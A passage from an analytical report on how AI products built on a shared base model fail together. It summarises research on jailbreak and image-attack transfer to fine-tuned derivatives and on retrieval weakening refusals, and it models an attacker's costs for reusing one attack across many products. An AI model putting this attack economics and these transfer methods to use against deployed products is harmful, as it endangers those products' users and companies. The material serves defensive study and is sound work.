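Angell and colleagues conclude that training a model to refuse can't fully solve the problem, and they recommend separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs. Such a classifier could catch attacks that exploit the base's weaknesses. But if many products use the same classifier, they also share its weaknesses.

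### A secret change to the weights

Several existing defences did little against attacks found by the search aimed at transfer. For derivatives of Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate without a defence was 69.6%. A filter for unnatural text left the rate unchanged, because the inputs read like ordinary language. Tan and colleagues lowered it to 66.6% by adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data, and to 54.6% with circuit breaking.

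They then proposed their own defence, in which the company secretly rearranges the base's weights before fine-tuning it. The rearranged model gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but after fine-tuning, the transfer rate for Llama 2 7B was only 18.2%. Across the eight bases, the rate fell from 63–89% to 16–34%. Ordinary performance barely changed. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it, and the share of valid code fell by three or four percentage points.

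This result is surprising. If the rearranged model has the same outputs as the base, every input that breaks the base must also break the rearranged model, so any protection has to arise during the fine-tuning that follows.

The rearrangement has two parts. One shuffles the order of the units inside each layer and adjusts the connections to match. This shouldn't affect fine-tuning, because training would update each unit just as it would have in its original position. Apart from rounding and chance, the result would be the same model with its units in a different order.

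The other part rescales pairs of weights whose effects multiply together, for instance by doubling one and halving the other. This can affect fine-tuning. Suppose the model uses the product of two weights, q and k, both equal to 1, and let L′ be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. One small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the product by about

−ηL′(q² + k²) = −2ηL′.

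If the company first changes q to 2 and k to 0.5, their product is still 1, but the same step now changes the product by −4.25ηL′. That change is about twice as large as it was before rescaling, so the rescaled model could end up behaving differently.

That mechanism is possible, but other results in the paper make it doubtful. Changing the learning rate directly had little effect on transfer, and protected and unprotected models had almost the same losses on ordinary test data. If fine-tuning had made the protected models very different from the unprotected ones, those losses might have differed more.

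The paper's explanation is that the protected model works on a different "representational basis" from the public one. But by its own equations, each rearranged part of a layer produces the same output as before, so the internal states passed between layers stay the same. On the measure that Angell and colleagues use, the protected base would therefore be identical to the original. Unrelated bases differ far more in their internal workings, yet inputs found on them often worked more than 60% of the time. It is hard to see why a rearranged copy of the right base should give better protection than an unrelated base does.

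The rearrangement may also have accidentally changed the model's outputs. Many language models, including Llama, rotate some of these quantities according to each word's position before multiplying them. The rescaling then cancels out only if both numbers in each rotated pair are scaled by the same factor. The published equations omit this condition. If the code also omits it, the protected model would not have been equivalent to the base.

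Tan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get around the defence by guessing the secret rearrangement. Even the best of ten guesses gave success rates of only 22–38% on three bases. This suggests the drop is repeatable but doesn't explain it. A more direct test would try the attack inputs on the rearranged model before any fine-tuning, when they should work as well as on the original, and then at intervals during training. Testing the shuffling and the rescaling separately would show which one causes the drop.

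Until someone does this, companies have little reason to rely on the defence. An attacker might get around it by searching on an unrelated base. If the effect holds up, though, each company could make its product less like its competitors' at almost no cost.

### Images and shared vision encoders

Many models accept images as well as text. They commonly have a *vision encoder* that turns the image into numbers, a language model that writes the answer, and a small connector between the two. An attacker can alter an image so that the model complies with harmful requests. Developers often reuse the same vision encoder in different models, so we might expect an image that works against one model to work easily against others with the same encoder.

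*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models that combined various vision encoders and language models, and found that image jailbreaks made on one model mostly don't work on others. An altered image always worked on the model used to create it but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. An image created against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

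The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, the models started from the same encoder, language model and connector weights, and differed only in whether they trained on some extra data. With the attack image, the original model scored about 87.5% for harmful, helpful answers, and the others scored 40–60%. An unaltered image gave a score of about 15%. Further training weakened the effect. An image made to attack a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above that model's 30% score without an attack.

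Transfer became strong when Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight close relatives of the target at once. Even then, it failed on a target whose developers had trained the connector alone before training it with the language model. The researchers suggest that how image information enters the language model is crucial. A shared encoder may therefore matter little if each developer trains a new connector.

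They also suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens has at most about 10^100 possible versions, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^2,000,000. With so many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits details of one model and need not work on another. They stress that transferable images may exist even though they found none.

*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later showed that this caution was justified. The researchers created attack images using the open model Qwen2-VL and tested them on versions they had fine-tuned to be safer. The table shows the success rates on 520 harmful requests for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each range covers four limits on how much the search could alter the image.

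| Parts that fine-tuning changed | Ordinary search | Search that allows for variation |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base itself) | 85–99% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 41–71% | 93.1% |
| Language model and connector | 43–65% | 92.6% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 0% | 89.2% |
| All three | 0% | 86.5% |

Attack images found on the base model with an ordinary search worked on the fine-tuned models about half the time when the vision encoder stayed frozen, and never when it changed. A second search looked for images that still worked when the encoder's weights shifted slightly at random, and those images usually worked after the real fine-tuning too. A tester who used only the ordinary search would wrongly conclude that retraining the encoder had removed the weakness.

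The high success rate depends partly on a written instruction that the stronger attack added to each request. Without it, the rate on the fully fine-tuned model fell from 86.5% to 17.7%. The instruction alone worked only 1.9% of the time, so the high rate required both the instruction and the rest of the attack. An answer counted as a success if it contained a set opening phrase and no words of refusal, and the instruction asked for that phrase. Some successes may therefore have contained little harmful content.

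Another test by Wang and colleagues avoids these problems. They gave the fully fine-tuned model text openings that tend to provoke toxic language, with no added instruction. Two automatic classifiers then rated the model's continuations. One classifier found toxic content in 15% of continuations without an attack and 58% with the image. The other found it in 5% and 49%. Images from the ordinary search made the continuations less toxic.

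Differences in how the targets were made may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. The targets in the later study all came from one finished model, as a company's products would, and the fine-tuning was fairly light, with fewer than 4,000 safety examples. Most of the models in the earlier study had only some parts in common. Sharing only an encoder barely helped the attacker, but sharing a complete base helped a great deal once the search allowed for small changes.

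A model that is retrained enough probably stops sharing its base's weaknesses. Attack images from Qwen2-VL worked poorly on Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. But neither study shows how much retraining is enough. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 205,000 examples and note that real projects may use millions.

Allowing for variation may also help less with text. Tan and colleagues adapted the idea to language models by adding random noise to the last layer during the search, but the transfer rate was 13–40%, little better than with the standard search. The adaptation was crude, since fine-tuning changes every layer. Still, an attacker may need different methods for text and images, even when a product inherits both weaknesses from the same base.

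## Do system prompts and retrieval make products fail independently?

Two products that differ only in their system prompts and retrieved documents run on the same weights, so only those inputs and random sampling can make them fail on different questions. Different prompts seem to have a modest effect. Retrieval can have a larger effect, but it can also introduce new failures that the products share.

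### Several roles on one model

Begin and colleagues tested prompts directly in their prediction-market study. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to two-choice questions. In one market, all ten had the same instructions. In another, each had its own role, such as sceptic or domain expert. In a third, each had a different *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token.

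| Market | Error correlation | Effective number of models, out of ten | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2% |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% |

The small gain in accuracy from different roles is within the margin of error. Using different roles cut the correlation by about a quarter. Changing the model family cut it by about two-fifths, from 0.68 to 0.40, in the separate runs outside the market described earlier.

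The earlier formula ρ_AB = r √(ρ_A ρ_B) gives another rough comparison, where r measures how similar two systems' underlying weaknesses are. If each role is as consistent with itself as the identical copies were with one another, r is 0.44/0.60, or about 0.73, compared with about 0.6 for different model families. Begin and colleagues did not measure how consistent each role was. If the roles made the answers more erratic, r is higher than 0.73.

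Raising the temperature reduces correlation by adding randomness. In a separate test, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62% on a test where guessing gives 50%. A higher temperature probably has the opposite effect to preference optimization, because the model gives its usual answers less consistently. Two products then fail together less often on questions the model usually gets wrong, but they also make new mistakes on questions it usually gets right.

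A prompt can make the correlation negative. When Begin and colleagues told some copies to work out the truth and bet against it, those copies' errors correlated at −0.33 with the honest copies' errors. Low correlation is therefore of little use unless both products also remain accurate.

### When a role changes the answer

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) gave three copies of a newer model, GPT-5.5 Chat, different roles in judging whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked whether the evidence covered every part of the claim. The table shows how strongly their errors correlated across six datasets.

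| Pair of roles | All datasets together | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.858 | 0.671 | 0.927 |
| Sceptic and domain expert | 0.645 | 0.405 | 0.867 |
| Sceptic and advocate | 0.516 | 0.288 | 0.983 |

The advocate and the expert made nearly the same mistakes, although their instructions differed. The sceptic's mistakes were somewhat more independent, but on one dataset they were almost identical to the advocate's.

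We can explain this pattern by treating a role as a threshold. Suppose the model scores each claim on how well the evidence supports it. The advocate accepts any claim above 0.4, and the sceptic accepts only those above 0.7. If a claim scores 0.5, the two disagree, so exactly one is wrong. But if a well-supported claim scores 0.2, both wrongly reject it, and if an unsupported claim scores 0.9, both wrongly accept it. Such roles can keep the products from making the same errors on borderline claims, but not on claims the model scores far too high or too low.

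Ji's attempt to improve the prompts fits this account. An automated search produced seven alternative sets of prompts, which Ji tested on 120 claims. The best set raised the panel's accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% by producing correct verdicts on seven claims where the original panel had declined to give one, which counted as an error. The improvement was not statistically significant after Ji adjusted for the number of alternatives tested, although the gain was similar on a second set of 120 claims.

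All eight versions of the prompts, including the original, got the same 49 claims wrong, and these were all the claims that the best version missed. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, we would expect fewer than one claim to be wrong under all eight. Some overlap was inevitable because several versions changed only one of the three prompts, but rewording did little to help with the hardest claims.

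A role is most likely to help if it corrects a habit that causes many errors, such as accepting claims too readily, or tells the model to make a check it would otherwise skip. A role that changes only the tone should help much less. A friendly banking assistant and a formal insurance assistant will probably give the same wrong date for a change in the law if both rely on what the base model learned in training. Even substantive instructions can just replace some errors with others, as they did when Fetterman told the security model to judge each script by its overall purpose.

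Roles can also reduce accuracy. In *MARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model answer questions while other copies reviewed its work. Giving the reviewers personalities, such as conservative or aggressive, lowered accuracy in 11 of 15 combinations of model and test. The researchers suggest that ordinary randomness already made the reviews vary, and that aggressive reviewers raised unfounded objections to correct answers. Using a second model did not reliably help either. When Mixtral answered difficult science questions, accuracy was 44.0% with Mixtral in every role and between 41.7% and 46.4% with some GPT-3.5 reviewers.

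The benefit of mixing models was clearer in a test of creativity. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents discuss a topic and write research proposals. They scored each set of proposals by estimating how many different ideas it contained. When the agents played inexperienced students, the average score was 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 3.40 for a group combining DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed group scored higher on 19 of 20 topics.

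A smaller test on five topics gave a different result. Mixing models did not increase the diversity score when the agents played students, but raised it by 34% when they played experts from different fields. The effect of roles also depended on how the discussion was organised. With DeepSeek-V3 alone, students produced more varied proposals than senior researchers without distinct roles under one format, and less varied proposals under another. These scores measure how much ideas differ, so two varied proposals could still contain the same mistake.

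### Why tests on teams are indirect evidence

All of these experiments used agents that worked as a team, whereas products from separate companies usually don't see one another's answers. In the market experiment, each copy saw the current price before it bet. Ji's agents read one another's arguments before giving a final verdict. That contact could make the agents' errors more alike than those of separate products.

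In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) measured how quickly agents' solutions become more alike when the agents share their work. They gave agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google optimisation problems such as packing circles into a space. After the agents read one another's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 in a single round. Using several models improved results in one of their experiments, but the gain almost disappeared when they left out one task.

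Separate products could be more alike than the agents in a team, because researchers usually write roles to be as different as possible, while two banks may give their assistants very similar instructions. Real system prompts also contain company policies, prices and lists of forbidden topics, which the role experiments left out. These can change answers much more than a personality does, but only on questions they cover.

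A better test would run one base model with each of several real products' system prompts and ask it the same customer questions several times under each prompt. If answers from different prompts correlated almost as strongly as repeated answers from one prompt, the prompts would add little independence.

### Different documents and shared sources

Retrieval can change an answer more directly than a role can, because it can supply a fact that the base model lacks. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 1,000 harmless factual questions. The models answered 4–10% correctly without documents and 82–92% correctly with documents that included the answer. With more distracting documents mixed in, accuracy was only 20–33%, so the benefit depends heavily on what the search returns.

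If two companies' products retrieve from different private documents, each can avoid errors that the other still makes. A hospital's assistant might look up the hospital's current dosing rules, while an insurer's assistant looks up which drugs its policies cover. Their errors on these topics then become less alike, but both assistants still rely on the base model for questions that neither company's documents cover.

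Retrieval can also cause errors. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) divides the process into four steps. The system splits documents into passages, searches for the passages closest to the question, ranks them again, and gives the best ones to the language model. Two products with the same base model necessarily share only the last step, but they may also share the others if they buy the same search service or use the same software.

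A model may also follow a bad passage when it would have answered correctly from memory. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) examined 240 cases in which models answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it, and concluded that retrieval had caused the error in 73% of them. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) found that retrieved text often overrode what larger models remembered, which made them more vulnerable to search errors.

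A shared source can therefore make products fail together even if they have different base models. Suppose a web search service returns an outdated page for 5% of questions, and a product repeats the outdated claim 80% of the time. Each product then gets 4% of questions wrong for this reason. If two products use the same service, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.80² = 3.2% of questions. If they use separate services whose errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.04² = 0.16%. A company that changes its base model but keeps the search service could still see its product fail together with others that use it.

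### Harmful requests

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the documents. For Llama 3 8B, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Harmful documents explain only a small part of this increase. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, yet Llama 3 8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when given one of these sets. In some cases the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. In others it added dangerous details it had learned in training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training,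 which mostly involves questions without documents, does not carry over fully to a task that looks like summarising.

In the later study, Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a less consistent effect from harmless documents. They wrote harmful questions answerable from Wikipedia, then controlled which articles each model received. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer to 346 of these questions.

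| Model | No documents | Includes the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer isn't always a harmful one, so the researchers also had three automatic classifiers judge safety. By that measure too, every model was least safe when a document contained the answer and safest when the documents were unrelated. Compared with no retrieval, documents on the same topic made Qwen less safe and Phi slightly less safe, but not the other three models. Llama's result conflicts with the earlier study, perhaps because the two studies used different versions of the model, different questions and different judges. Longer input alone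 can't explain the loss of safety, because the models gave few unsafe answers when the documents were unrelated.

Both studies suggest the base model and the retrieved documents each affect which harmful requests succeed. An and colleagues found that many questions that got unsafe answers without retrieval also got them with it, and that other questions got unsafe answers only with retrieval. The same documents affected different models differently. A chemical supplier's assistant might therefore reveal dangerous details that a payroll assistant on the same base would not, because the supplier's documents contain them. The assistants of two chemical suppliers with similar safety manuals could reveal the same details.

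Retrieval can also disrupt jailbreaks. In tests by An and colleagues, attack prompts that worked on a model without retrieval tended to fail once the system added retrieved documents. Searching for attack prompts while the documents were present worked better, but the attack prompt could change which documents the system retrieved. Different document collections may therefore make it harder to reuse one attack on several products, even though retrieval makes some direct harmful requests more likely to succeed.

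These experiments can't show whether retrieval changes social biases, such as gender bias in ranking CVs. Retrieved documents might reduce the influence of the base model's stereotypes by supplying relevant facts about each applicant. But if the company retrieves its past hiring decisions as examples, those decisions could add their own bias.

### Fewer shared failures, higher correlation

Retrieval can reduce the number of failures two products share while making the remaining failures more correlated. Suppose two products use the same base model and each fails on 20% of questions, 12% because of missing facts and 8% because of faulty reasoning.

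In this example, faulty reasoning makes both products fail on the same 8% of questions every time. When the base model lacks a fact, each product guesses independently and is wrong half the time. Each product guesses wrong on 12% of questions, so the base must lack the needed fact on 24%. Both guesses are wrong on a quarter of those, or 6% of all questions. Without retrieval, both products therefore fail on 8% + 6% = 14% of questions.

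The table shows what happens if retrieval supplies some or all of the missing facts and the products use them correctly.

| Documents | Each product fails | Both fail | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14% | 0.63 |
| Each product has a different half of the missing facts | 14% | 8% | 0.50 |
| Both products have the same half | 14% | 11% | 0.75 |
| Both have the same half, and outdated pages mislead both on another 2% of questions | 16% | 13% | 0.78 |
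| Both products have all the missing facts | 8% | 8% | 1.00 |

With complete documents, joint failures fall from 14% to 8%, but the correlation rises from 0.63 to 1 because only the shared reasoning errors remain. Each product is much more accurate, but comparing their answers no longer catches any errors, whereas without retrieval the second product correctly answered 6 of every 20 questions that the first got wrong. A buyer who looked only at the correlation would think retrieval had made matters worse, but each product's accuracy alone would lead them to overestimate the value of a second opinion.

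Giving products different documents makes their failures most independent when each product has half of the missing facts. Different documents reduce both the joint failure rate and the correlation, but they cannot bring joint failures below the 8% caused by faulty reasoning. Real reasoning errors are less consistent than this example assumes, and a document that includes a worked solution might fix some of them.

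None of the retrieval studies described here compares error correlation with and without documents. A tester could do so by asking two products the same questions with no documents, with each product's own documents, and with one shared collection. *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way to sort the resulting errors by whether the retrieved text contains the correct answer. If both products fail even though both retrieved text containing the answer, their shared base model is a more likely cause than the search.

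## What an attacker gains by targeting the shared base

An attacker who finds a weakness in a base model can try it on every product built on that base. Inputs found by a standard search on the base succeed on a derivative only about half as often as inputs found by searching on the derivative itself. Reusing one attack can still be more efficient, because the attacker searches only once.

### A cost model

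Suppose an attacker wants to break n products with the same base. Finding an attack on the base costs C, and that attack then succeeds on each product with probability t. A separate attack costs c for each product and succeeds with probability s. If each success is worth v, the shared attack earns more on average when

n(tv) − C > n(sv − c), or equivalently n(c − (s − t)v) > C.

An attacker who reuses one attack saves the cost of building a separate attack for each product, but the reused attack fails more often. The expected loss per product is the drop in success rate multiplied by the value of a successful attack. If the saving per product is larger than this loss, the shared attack pays better once there are enough products. If the saving is smaller, separate attacks always pay better.

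Tan and colleagues' averages for five derivatives of Llama 2 7B give t = 0.244 and s = 0.474. The table combines them with the illustrative values v = 100 and C = c = 40.

| Products | Average profit, shared attack | Average profit, separate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15.6 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 33.2 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 204 | 74 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 740 |

The shared attack is the better option for an attacker targeting three or more products. It also remains useful as companies release new products on the same base, since the attacker can try the same inputs on them.

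In the model, every success adds the same value. That doesn't fit an attacker who only wants a dangerous answer, because one success is enough. Anyone who has the base's weights can also get such an answer by training away its refusals, without attacking a product. The model better fits an attacker who wants something that each product holds separately, such as customer records or permission to make payments. Tan and colleagues measured harmful answers, so their rates are only a stand-in for the success rates of such attacks.

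### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the smallest number of products at which the shared attack is profitable and beats separate attacks.

| Assumption | t | s | Products needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 24.4% | 47.4% | 3 |
| The attacker picks the wrong base half the time, and wrong guesses always fail | 12.2% | 47.4% | 9 |
| Product filters stop half of all attacks that would have succeeded | 12.2% | 23.7% | 4 |
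| The attacker uses a different search method, AutoDAN | 6.2% | 15.8% | 7 |
| The search on the base costs ten times as much | 24.4% | 47.4% | 24 |
| Each success is worth 10 | 24.4% | 47.4% | 17 |
| Each success is worth 200 | 24.4% | 47.4% | Never |

**Knowing the base.** If the attacker guesses the base correctly less than about 30% of the time, and wrong guesses always fail, separate attacks are always the better choice at these values. An attacker who is right 80% of the time needs four products instead of three for attacking the base to be the better choice. Companies can't count on keeping the base secret, because lineage tests can often identify it from a product's answers alone. Wrong guesses also don't always fail, since inputs from a stronger search often work on derivatives of unrelated bases.

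A filter that stops half of all attacks makes separate attacks unprofitable, but a shared attack is still profitable against four or more products. Filters help more if they differ between products, so that an attacker has to adapt to each one. If they stop half of the reused inputs but none of the tailored ones, the shared attack needs nine products to be worthwhile, the same number as with the wrong guesses about the base.

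Some safeguards that a company adds have little effect. Tan and colleagues tested one such safeguard, instructions reminding the model to follow its safety rules, on derivatives of four base models. It lowered the success rate of their stronger search by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

Separate attacks always pay better when a success is worth more than c/(s − t), or about 174. A bank's assistant with access to accounts might therefore attract an attack designed for it alone. When a success is worth only 10, a separate attack costs 40 for an average return of under 5, so no attacker seeking profit would make one. The shared attack is still profitable at that value if it targets at least 17 products. Small companies that seem too unimportant to attack may therefore be at risk because of the base they chose.

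A popular base probably also attracts more people who look for and report its flaws, which could raise the cost of finding a new attack. At the original rates, the shared attack remains the better choice as long as C is below 17 per product. With 1,000 products, that holds even if the search costs almost 17,000, or about 425 times as much as a separate attack. To make separate attacks the better choice, defenders would therefore have to raise the cost roughly in proportion to the number of products. They could also lower t, and below 7.4% an attacker would always do better with separate attacks. None of the jailbreak experiments described here compares popular bases with obscure ones, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

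The comparison may also favor separate attacks too much. Their 47.4% success rate requires access to the derivative's weights, which many companies keep secret. For an attacker who can't make a separate attack, two products are enough to cover the cost of the shared one. The stronger search has a transfer rate of 69.6% for the same base. At that rate, the shared attack would be the better choice for five or more products even if separate attacks always succeeded, as long as the costs stayed the same.

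### The chance that most products fall at once

When the products' failures are correlated, the attack is much more likely to break nearly all of them, but the average number it breaks stays the same. With ten products and a 24.4% success rate, that average is 2.44 whether the failures are independent or identical.

| How the ten products' failures are related | None fall | Eight or more fall |
|---|---|---|
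| Independent | 6.1% | 0.03% |
| The input must first break the base, then each product falls or resists independently | 55.0% | 4.1% |
| All ten stand or fall together | 75.6% | 24.4% |

The middle row shows the chance if only inputs that broke the base can work on its derivatives. For Llama 2 7B, these inputs covered 45% of requests, and about 54% of them also worked on the average derivative. When an input breaks the base, the chance that at least eight of ten products also fail is 9.1%, so the overall chance is 0.45 × 9.1%, or 4.1%. That is about 120 times the chance if the products fail independently, but only a sixth of the chance if they always fail together.

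The evidence seems closest to the middle row, although nobody has published a count of how many derivatives each input broke. The transfer measure counts only inputs that also broke the base, so some dependence between derivatives is very likely. The true figure may be higher than 4.1%, because the middle row does not account for evidence that some inputs transfer better than others. The available rates neither rule out nor directly support a figure near 24.4%.

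An attacker who wants a steady income cares mainly about the average. The chance of a mass failure matters more to someone who wants to disrupt a whole industry, or to an insurer that covers many of the affected companies.

Correlation also helps an attacker choose inputs. Under the assumptions of the middle row, an attacker who tests every input on a private copy of the base can discard the 55% that would fail on every product. Each remaining input has a 54% chance of working on any given product and a 9.1% chance of breaking at least eight of ten products. The companies never see the discarded inputs, so they get no warning from them.

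### How many products share a base

The cost model requires the number of products built on each base, but most public data are counts of models. Hugging Face is the best source of these counts. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and their derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The share built on Meta's models, including Llama, peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

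Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source and method. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which also lists 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* gives two earlier Hugging Face counts. The largest figure is Alibaba's own, reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

| Count | Date | Qwen models |
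|---|---|---|
| Models that use Qwen as their base | March 2026 | Over 113,000 |
| Repositories tagged with Qwen's name | March 2026 | Over 200,000 |
| Derivatives counted by Hugging Face | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Derivatives claimed by Alibaba | August 2026 | Over 300,000 |

Hugging Face's August figure is 2.6 times its count for all of Meta's models. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

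These counts include hobby projects, compressed copies and abandoned experiments, but omit the models many companies use in their products and never publish. Counts based on recorded lineage also miss derivatives whose developers didn't name the parent. Laufer and colleagues note that their family trees include only relationships logged on Hugging Face.

A model family also contains many separate targets. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and models of different sizes have different weights. An attack found with a standard search on one size may therefore fail on derivatives of another, as happened with the two Llama 2 models. If the 151,448 derivatives were spread evenly over 460 models, each would have about 330. The real distribution is probably very uneven, with some versions having many more and others almost none. Even 330 is far more than the three the attacker needs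 in the example, but only a fraction of those derivatives are in products worth attacking.

Downloads are similarly concentrated. About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, according to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Lambert and Brand found that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters account for about a third of downloads of the models they track. Most of the bases that Tan and colleagues tested are in this range, so their experiments cover a popular size, though not the newest models. But a download is only a request for a model's files, which automated tools can repeat many times.

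Scientific papers show which models researchers actually use, but not which are used commercially. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among 2026 papers using a single model family, 44.0% used one with open weights, and 49.9% of those used Qwen. A flaw in a popular Qwen model could therefore also affect many research results at once.

Some commercial developers name the base model they used. Cisco, for example, says it built the security model Foundation-Sec-8B from Llama 3.1 8B. In other cases outsiders can only guess, as with the Google and Writer models that gave almost identical wrong answers. Those models may share a base, they may have been trained on the same answers, or there may be a mistake in the data.

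### Real attacks

None of the studies described here documents a real attack in which someone found a weakness in an open base and used it to break several companies' products. The evidence that weaknesses transfer from a base to its derivatives comes from models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. In 2023, Zou and colleagues transferred suffixes from open models to commercial chatbots, but those chatbots were not known to be derived from the open models.

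The absence of reported attacks through a shared base is weak evidence that they are rare. A company that finds a harmful answer in its logs can see the prompt, but not where the attacker developed it. To recognise a shared attack, several companies would have to compare their logs and know that they use the same base, and competitors have little reason to share that information.

### Repairing a released base

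The developer of a base model can fix a flaw once, but whether the fix reaches products depends on how companies run the model. If they use it through a service the developer hosts, the developer can replace the model for all of them at once. If they downloaded the weights, each has its own copy, which the developer can't recall or change.

Some companies may never learn that a repaired version exists. Lambert and Brand note that a company can download a model once, install it on its own computers and never use the public version again. Such a deployment may serve millions of people but counts as a single download in the statistics.

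A company that does learn of the repair usually has to rebuild its product. With full fine-tuning, it has to repeat the training on the repaired base and test the result. A LoRA adapter may be easier to move, because the company can add the same matrix BA to the repaired weights W′ instead of the old weights W. But the company trained the adapter on W, so the adapter may work less well on W′ or partly undo the repair. The developer could also publish the weight changes W′ − W for companies to add to their own models. By the first-order argument, this should work best when the repair and the fine-tuning are both small and affect different behaviour. The experiments described here don't test either shortcut.

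Repairs to the base also have to pass through intermediate models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that developers have adapted at least twice. Some of the family trees that Laufer and colleagues mapped have chains of nearly 40 generations. If one developer in a chain doesn't rebuild their model, every later model keeps the old flaw unless its own developer goes back to the repaired base.

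In the cost model, repairing only some of the products does little to discourage the attacker, because two vulnerable products are enough to cover the cost of the shared attack. If 1,000 companies use the base and 998 of them repair their products, the attack still earns an average of 8.8 from the remaining two. Publishing the repair may also help the attacker, who can compare the old and new weights or search for inputs that work only on the old version.

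### Disclosing the base

A warning about a flawed base model is useful only to companies that know they depend on that model. A company that buys an assistant from a vendor may not know which base the vendor used, and the vendor may know which model it adapted but not which earlier models that one was built from.

Documentation tends to get thinner as one model is built on another. Laufer and colleagues compared model cards, which describe a model's uses and risks. On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derivatives have a card with a phrase marking it as automatically generated. A warning in the base model's card may therefore be missing from the derivative's.

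Licences can require developers to pass information on, but the terms often change too. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, about 15% had different licences. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different licence from their parent's most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has that requirement. Laufer and colleagues conclude that legal enforcement influences developers less than the pressure towards openness does.

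Companies need more than the base model's name to check it. The Open Source Initiative argues that when a developer releases weights without the data and code, the developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. A company with only the weights can test the model's behaviour, but it can't search the training data for poisoned documents or retrain the model without them.

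Publicly disclosing a product's base also tells attackers which base to search. In the example, this lowers the number of products they need from nine to three if they would otherwise guess wrong half the time. Disclosure helps them less if they can already identify the base from the product's answers. A company could avoid most of this risk by telling its customers and the base's developer privately, which would be enough for them to send and receive warnings. None of the studies described here measures whether disclosure leads to faster repairs or fewer successful attacks.

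### Testing the base once

Testing a base has the same economic advantage as attacking it, because one search can reveal possible weaknesses in every derivative. If the companies that build on the base share the cost, they can afford a much more thorough search than any of them could alone. The tester can also give them the inputs that made the base fail, so each company can check which ones work on its own product.

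That check would miss many weaknesses. At the example's rates, a company that only replayed the base's inputs would find failures on about half as many requests as a direct attacker could. Testing with the stronger search would narrow or close this gap.

Testing the base also can't reveal flaws that a company adds later. A model may stop refusing harmful requests after training on harmless data, and fine-tuning can activate dormant behaviour that an attacker planted. Companies therefore need to test their own products after adapting them. For ordinary planted triggers, though, a single scan of the base can give every company a list of inputs to block.

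### Using different bases

If ten companies split evenly between two bases, an attacker has to pay for two searches to reach them all. With the original numbers, this lowers the average profit from 204 to 164, so targeting the shared bases is still much more profitable than separate attacks, which earn 74. Separate attacks become more profitable only when the ten companies use five bases, with two companies on each.

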